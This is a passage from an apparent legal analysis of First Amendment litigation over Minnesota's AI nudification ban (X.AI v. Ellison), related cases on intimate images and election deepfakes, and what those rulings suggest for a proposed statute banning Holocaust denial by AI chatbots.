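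X brought its own challenge to the Minnesota law in April 2025. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Minnesota's law had survived so far, while California's remained blocked. Neither Provinzino nor the appeals court decided whether the Minnesota law satisfies the First Amendment, so the difference does not show that judges there are more lenient toward speech restrictions.

### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

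The case closest to the model statute is *X.AI v. Ellison*, which concerns a Minnesota law against AI "nudification". The law defines this as altering or generating an image of an identifiable person so that it shows an intimate part the original did not. The result must be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the body part belongs to the person depicted. The law prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other software from letting people use it to nudify images.

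A company can face a civil penalty of up to $500,000 per violation, and victims can sue for damages. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports xAI's point that a company can be liable without knowing about an image or intending anyone to make it. *Act Summary* (Davis and Pampuch, 2026) describes an exception for software that requires substantial technical or artistic skill from a human creator who controls the result.

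Like the model statute, this law binds the company that offers an AI system, not the person who uses it. Neither law requires intent, and both apply even to output that only one user sees.

Minnesota's legislators had unusually concrete evidence of harm. Three women testified that a man they knew had used AI to make pornographic images of them from ordinary photographs. One of them said he had done the same to more than 80 other women. Another, who was six months pregnant when she found out, stopped going to work because she did not know who had seen the images. RAINN, an organisation that campaigns against sexual violence, submitted an estimate that an image tool on a social media site had produced three million realistic sexualised pictures in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. The tool was Grok's, according to *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification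 ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

This is much closer to the "actual problem" the Supreme Court required in *Brown*, the video game case, than anything a state could now offer about Holocaust denial by AI. Only one of the 198 legislators who voted opposed the bill. Governor Tim Walz signed it on 7 May 2026, and it took effect on 1 August.

### Whose speech a nudified image is

xAI sued on 27 July, claiming that the law violated the First Amendment. The state replied that the company had no speech of its own at stake. In the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), its lawyers pointed out that xAI's complaint calls Grok Imagine, its image generator, a "tool" and describes its output as images and videos "that users create". If any speech is involved, they argued, it belongs to the users.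 They also cited *Garcia*, the Florida chatbot case, for treating an AI app as a product.

The state then argued that xAI could not sue on its users' behalf. A company may sometimes raise other people's free speech rights when a law is too broad, but only if its interests align with theirs. xAI's rules forbid users from nudifying real people, and it has sued users for breaking them. The state concluded that xAI was an opponent of the users whose rights it wanted to defend.

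Oddly, that argument would make a company that tries to prevent abuse less able to challenge a badly written law than one that welcomes abuse. It also does not address xAI's objection that the law covers many images xAI's own rules would allow. In *Smith v. California*, the Supreme Court let a bookseller challenge a law on the ground that it would reduce his readers' access to lawful books.

xAI has a similar complaint. It told the court that it would suspend features for users in Minnesota because it feared fines, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026).

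The state's argument, if a court accepted it, would help a state defend the model statute against most large developers, which do not want their models to deny the Holocaust. It would not work against Gab, which instructed its chatbots to do so. The comparison with a tool also suits an image editor better than a chatbot, because someone who uploads a photograph and asks for a change has decided what the picture should show. The user in output (a) asked an open question and received a denial without having decided what the answer should say. For that output, the state would have to argue instead that nobody is speaking and that the reader has no right to the answer.

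### Whether the law is about content

xAI considers the law content-based and therefore subject to strict scrutiny. Minnesota answers that it regulates what a tool can do, not what an image expresses. Its lawyers cited a 2026 appeals court ruling that code for making guns with a 3D printer was not expressive. They added that nudity is not inherently expressive either, and that the ban treats politicians and pop stars alike.

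The first part of this answer is weak. An official has to look at what an image shows to decide whether a company broke the law. Under *Reed*, the case about church signs, a rule that depends on a message is content-based. Minnesota relies on decisions that let cities regulate strip clubs because of the crime around them, but its concern here is the images themselves.

The state's argument about equal treatment is stronger. The ban does not favour one side of any debate, so it might qualify for the more relaxed scrutiny that Justice Kagan described in *Chiles*, though the model statute would not.

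### The arguments on interest and tailoring

Minnesota says xAI has conceded that the state's interest is compelling, but in the words Minnesota quotes, xAI acknowledged only a "legitimate interest" in stopping people from disseminating fake nude images without consent. xAI argued that creating an image and sharing it raise different interests. The state replied that the injury begins when the image appears, because the person who requested it has already seen it.

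The two sides disagree much more about tailoring. xAI complained in its reply brief, which Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) quotes, that the legislature had left out every element that might have narrowed the law:

- It does not ask whether the person in the image consented.
- It does not require the company to know about the image or intend it.
- It applies even if nobody shares the image.
- It does not protect companies that police misuse.
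- It has no exemption for art, politics, medicine, science, religion or education.

These omissions matter more because the definition of an intimate part includes the buttocks, groin and inner thigh. Kathryn Tewson, a legal commentator whom Techdirt quotes, thinks Grok would break the law if she uploaded a picture of herself in a sundress and asked it to show her in a bikini. Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on* describes another example from the lawsuit, an AI image of the politicians J.D. Pritzker and Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers.

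The state has an answer to each example. Nobody would mistake true satire for a real photograph, so the realism requirement protects it. A satirist who wants an image of a shirtless politician can make one in Photoshop, which falls within the exception for skilled work. A consenting adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take a photograph.

These answers do not fit together well. An obviously fake satirical image is lawful whether the satirist uses Photoshop or Grok, but if the image looks real, the state would allow it when made with Photoshop and punish it when made with Grok. The argument that people can make the image some other way also resembles Colorado's failed argument in *Chiles* that the counsellor could speak elsewhere. It is more persuasive if a court sees the law as a rule about tools. Minnesota cited a 2024 ruling on software that breaks DVD locks, in which the judges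 noted that a teacher could show the same clip with an ordinary player.

Minnesota's argument about less restrictive means is more convincing. xAI argued that the state could rely on existing laws, including the federal Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove intimate images when victims ask. The state's lawyers replied that these laws help only after someone has found the image, and that more than half of victims do not know who made it. They compared relying on such laws to setting out buckets under a leak instead of stopping it. The Supreme Court demanded this kind of comparison of how well two measures work in *Playboy* and *Ashcroft*.

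It may be too early to call the federal law ineffective. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up their removal systems, only about ten weeks before Minnesota's ban took effect. In *Playboy*, the government lost partly because of similar uncertainty about whether a milder rule worked.

xAI also has to meet the demanding standard for striking down a whole law, which compares its unconstitutional applications with its lawful ones. The state noted that xAI had submitted a single declaration and no figures on how many lawful images the ban would block. By contrast, the company has boasted of its enforcement, reporting 73,604 referrals to the national centre for missing and exploited children in 2026 and at least 244 resulting arrests. These figures show serious abuse, but they concern sexual images of children, which states can already ban. They don't reveal how much lawful material the law would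 restrict.

### Three refusals and a one-sentence order

Judge Donovan Frank has not ruled on any of these arguments. xAI asked for an emergency order on 29 July, three days before the law took effect. Frank refused it on 31 July because the company had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the bill (Frank, 2026, *Order*). He cited Provinzino's ruling on Franson's delay and scheduled a fuller hearing for 19 August.

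The day before that hearing, the US Justice Department filed a statement supporting xAI's challenge. It argued that Minnesota's law goes further than federal law and warned that heavy state regulation could slow the AI industry, but it took no position on the injunction. It had already joined xAI's suit in Colorado.

Frank refused a preliminary injunction on 4 September. He found that xAI's delay strongly suggested it faced no irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later judgment could not repair, and that the public interest favoured the state. He called the constitutional issues "complex" and expected to decide them when he ruled on the state's request to dismiss the case. He did not discuss who was likely to win, according to AI Challenge Watch's litigation tracker, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. A few days later, he refused to suspend the law during an appeal (Miller, 2026, *xAI loses bid to freeze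 Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*).

Techdirt criticised Frank for treating a loss of free speech as less than irreparable. In 1976 the Supreme Court said that losing First Amendment freedoms, even briefly, is an irreparable injury. But in *Maixner v. Eidsness* (2026), the Eighth Circuit reversed an injunction in a First Amendment case because the lower court had presumed irreparable harm instead of examining the evidence for it. Frank had good reason to think the appeals court cared about delay.

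The Eighth Circuit nevertheless granted xAI's request on 2 October and put the law on hold during the appeal. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that xAI had disputed the finding of delay and said its tool has "rigorous protections" against sexualised images of real people. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports that the one-sentence order gave no reasons. No further ruling appears to have been issued by early December.

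Courts usually suspend a law during an appeal only if the challenger has a reasonable chance of winning, so the order is mildly encouraging for xAI. But the appeal is about Frank's refusal of an injunction. The judges might think he was too harsh about a delay of less than three months, compared with Franson's delay of 16 months, without having a settled view on the First Amendment.

### Why Minnesota's law on intimate images survived

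A different Minnesota law survived strict scrutiny in 2020, in *State v. Casillas*. Michael Casillas used his former girlfriend's passwords to get into her online accounts and found a video of her having sex with another man. He sent it to 44 people and posted it online. Prosecutors charged him under a 2016 law against sharing private sexual images without consent. A state appeals court found the law too broad, but the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld it.

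The court in *Casillas* upheld the law because it passed strict scrutiny, a test that would have been unnecessary if the images the law covered had no First Amendment protection. The state's nudification brief overstates the decision by citing it as placing such images outside the First Amendment. In 2019, Vermont's highest court also upheld its state's law under strict scrutiny, while Illinois's upheld its law under intermediate scrutiny.

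The Minnesota law survived because legislators had limited it in ways that later lawmakers mostly did not copy:

| Feature | Law in *Casillas* | Nudification law | Model statute on denial | Redrafted statute on denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protects an identifiable person | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Applies only without that person's consent | Yes | No | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Requires knowledge or intent | Intentional sharing, by someone who knew or should have known there was no consent | No | No | Yes |
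| Applies only if someone shares the material | Yes | No | No | No |
| Exempts legitimate uses | Yes, including medicine, education and matters of public interest | Only through the exception for skilled human work | No | Yes |
| Neutral between opinions | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The redrafted denial statute copies the two easiest features to copy, a knowledge requirement and exemptions for legitimate uses. Requiring an identifiable victim would turn it into something close to a defamation law. Lawmakers also could not make it neutral between viewpoints and still target Holocaust denial.

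The ruling in *Casillas* depended on privacy. The video was about a private person's sex life and contributed nothing to public debate, so the state could restrict it without affecting arguments about politics or history. Holocaust denial is false and usually malicious, but it is a claim about a public event.

### What the rulings suggest about a denial ban

Only three of these cases produced a ruling on whether a law satisfies the First Amendment:

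| Case | Whom the law binds | Test applied | Ground of decision | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Kohls v. Bonta*, AB 2839 | People who distribute election fakes | Strict scrutiny | First Amendment | Struck down |
| *Kohls v. Bonta*, AB 2655 | Large platforms | None | Section 230 | Struck down |
| Challenge to Hawaii's Act 191 | People who distribute election fakes | Strict scrutiny | First Amendment | Struck down |
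| *Kohls v. Ellison* | People who share election fakes | None | Right to sue, and delay | In force |
| *X.AI v. Ellison* | Companies that offer AI tools | None so far | Delay, then an order without reasons | On hold during appeal |
| *State v. Casillas* | People who share private sexual images | Strict scrutiny | First Amendment | Upheld |

The forecast fit the rulings in California and Hawaii, where judges struck down laws about political messages because they were poorly tailored. *Casillas* is an exception, although that law was not about AI. Three rulings are too few to give a reliable success rate, and they are not a random sample, because governments and challengers choose which cases to fight. No court has yet decided on free speech grounds whether a state may forbid a company's AI system from producing a particular kind of content. xAI's suits over California's training-data law and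 Colorado's AI Act have not settled that question.

A denial ban would be easier to defend than the election laws in one respect, because the model statute would fine only companies, not people who deny the Holocaust. Mendez and Park were protecting people who faced lawsuits or prosecution for making jokes about politicians, a kind of speech American courts value highly.

In most other respects, a ban on output (a) would be harder to defend than the deepfake and nudification laws. A fake video of a candidate wrongs a particular person, and the state can argue that a correction after the election comes too late. Minnesota can name women whose photographs a man used. Output (a) does not depict anyone, and it harms survivors as members of a large group. The deepfake and nudification laws also require a fake to look real enough that viewers mistake it for a record of a real event. A denialist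 answer is an assertion that readers can check against the historical evidence, even if many of them will not.

A state could come much closer to these laws by forbidding realistic fakes of real people. For example, it could ban convincing AI-made videos in which a named, living Holocaust survivor says she invented her testimony. The law could require proof that she had not consented and that the maker knew the video was false, and it could apply regardless of the opinion the video expressed. Such a law would be much like the one in *Casillas*, but it would not stop a chatbot from claiming in plain text that the gas chambers were for disinfection.

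If the courts uphold Minnesota's nudification law, states will have more room to regulate what AI tools can do to identifiable people. But a state defending the model statute would still have to explain why it had singled out an opinion. If the courts strike down the nudification law because it lacks exemptions and a knowledge requirement, the model statute would be very hard to defend, since it has the same gaps and much weaker evidence of harm.
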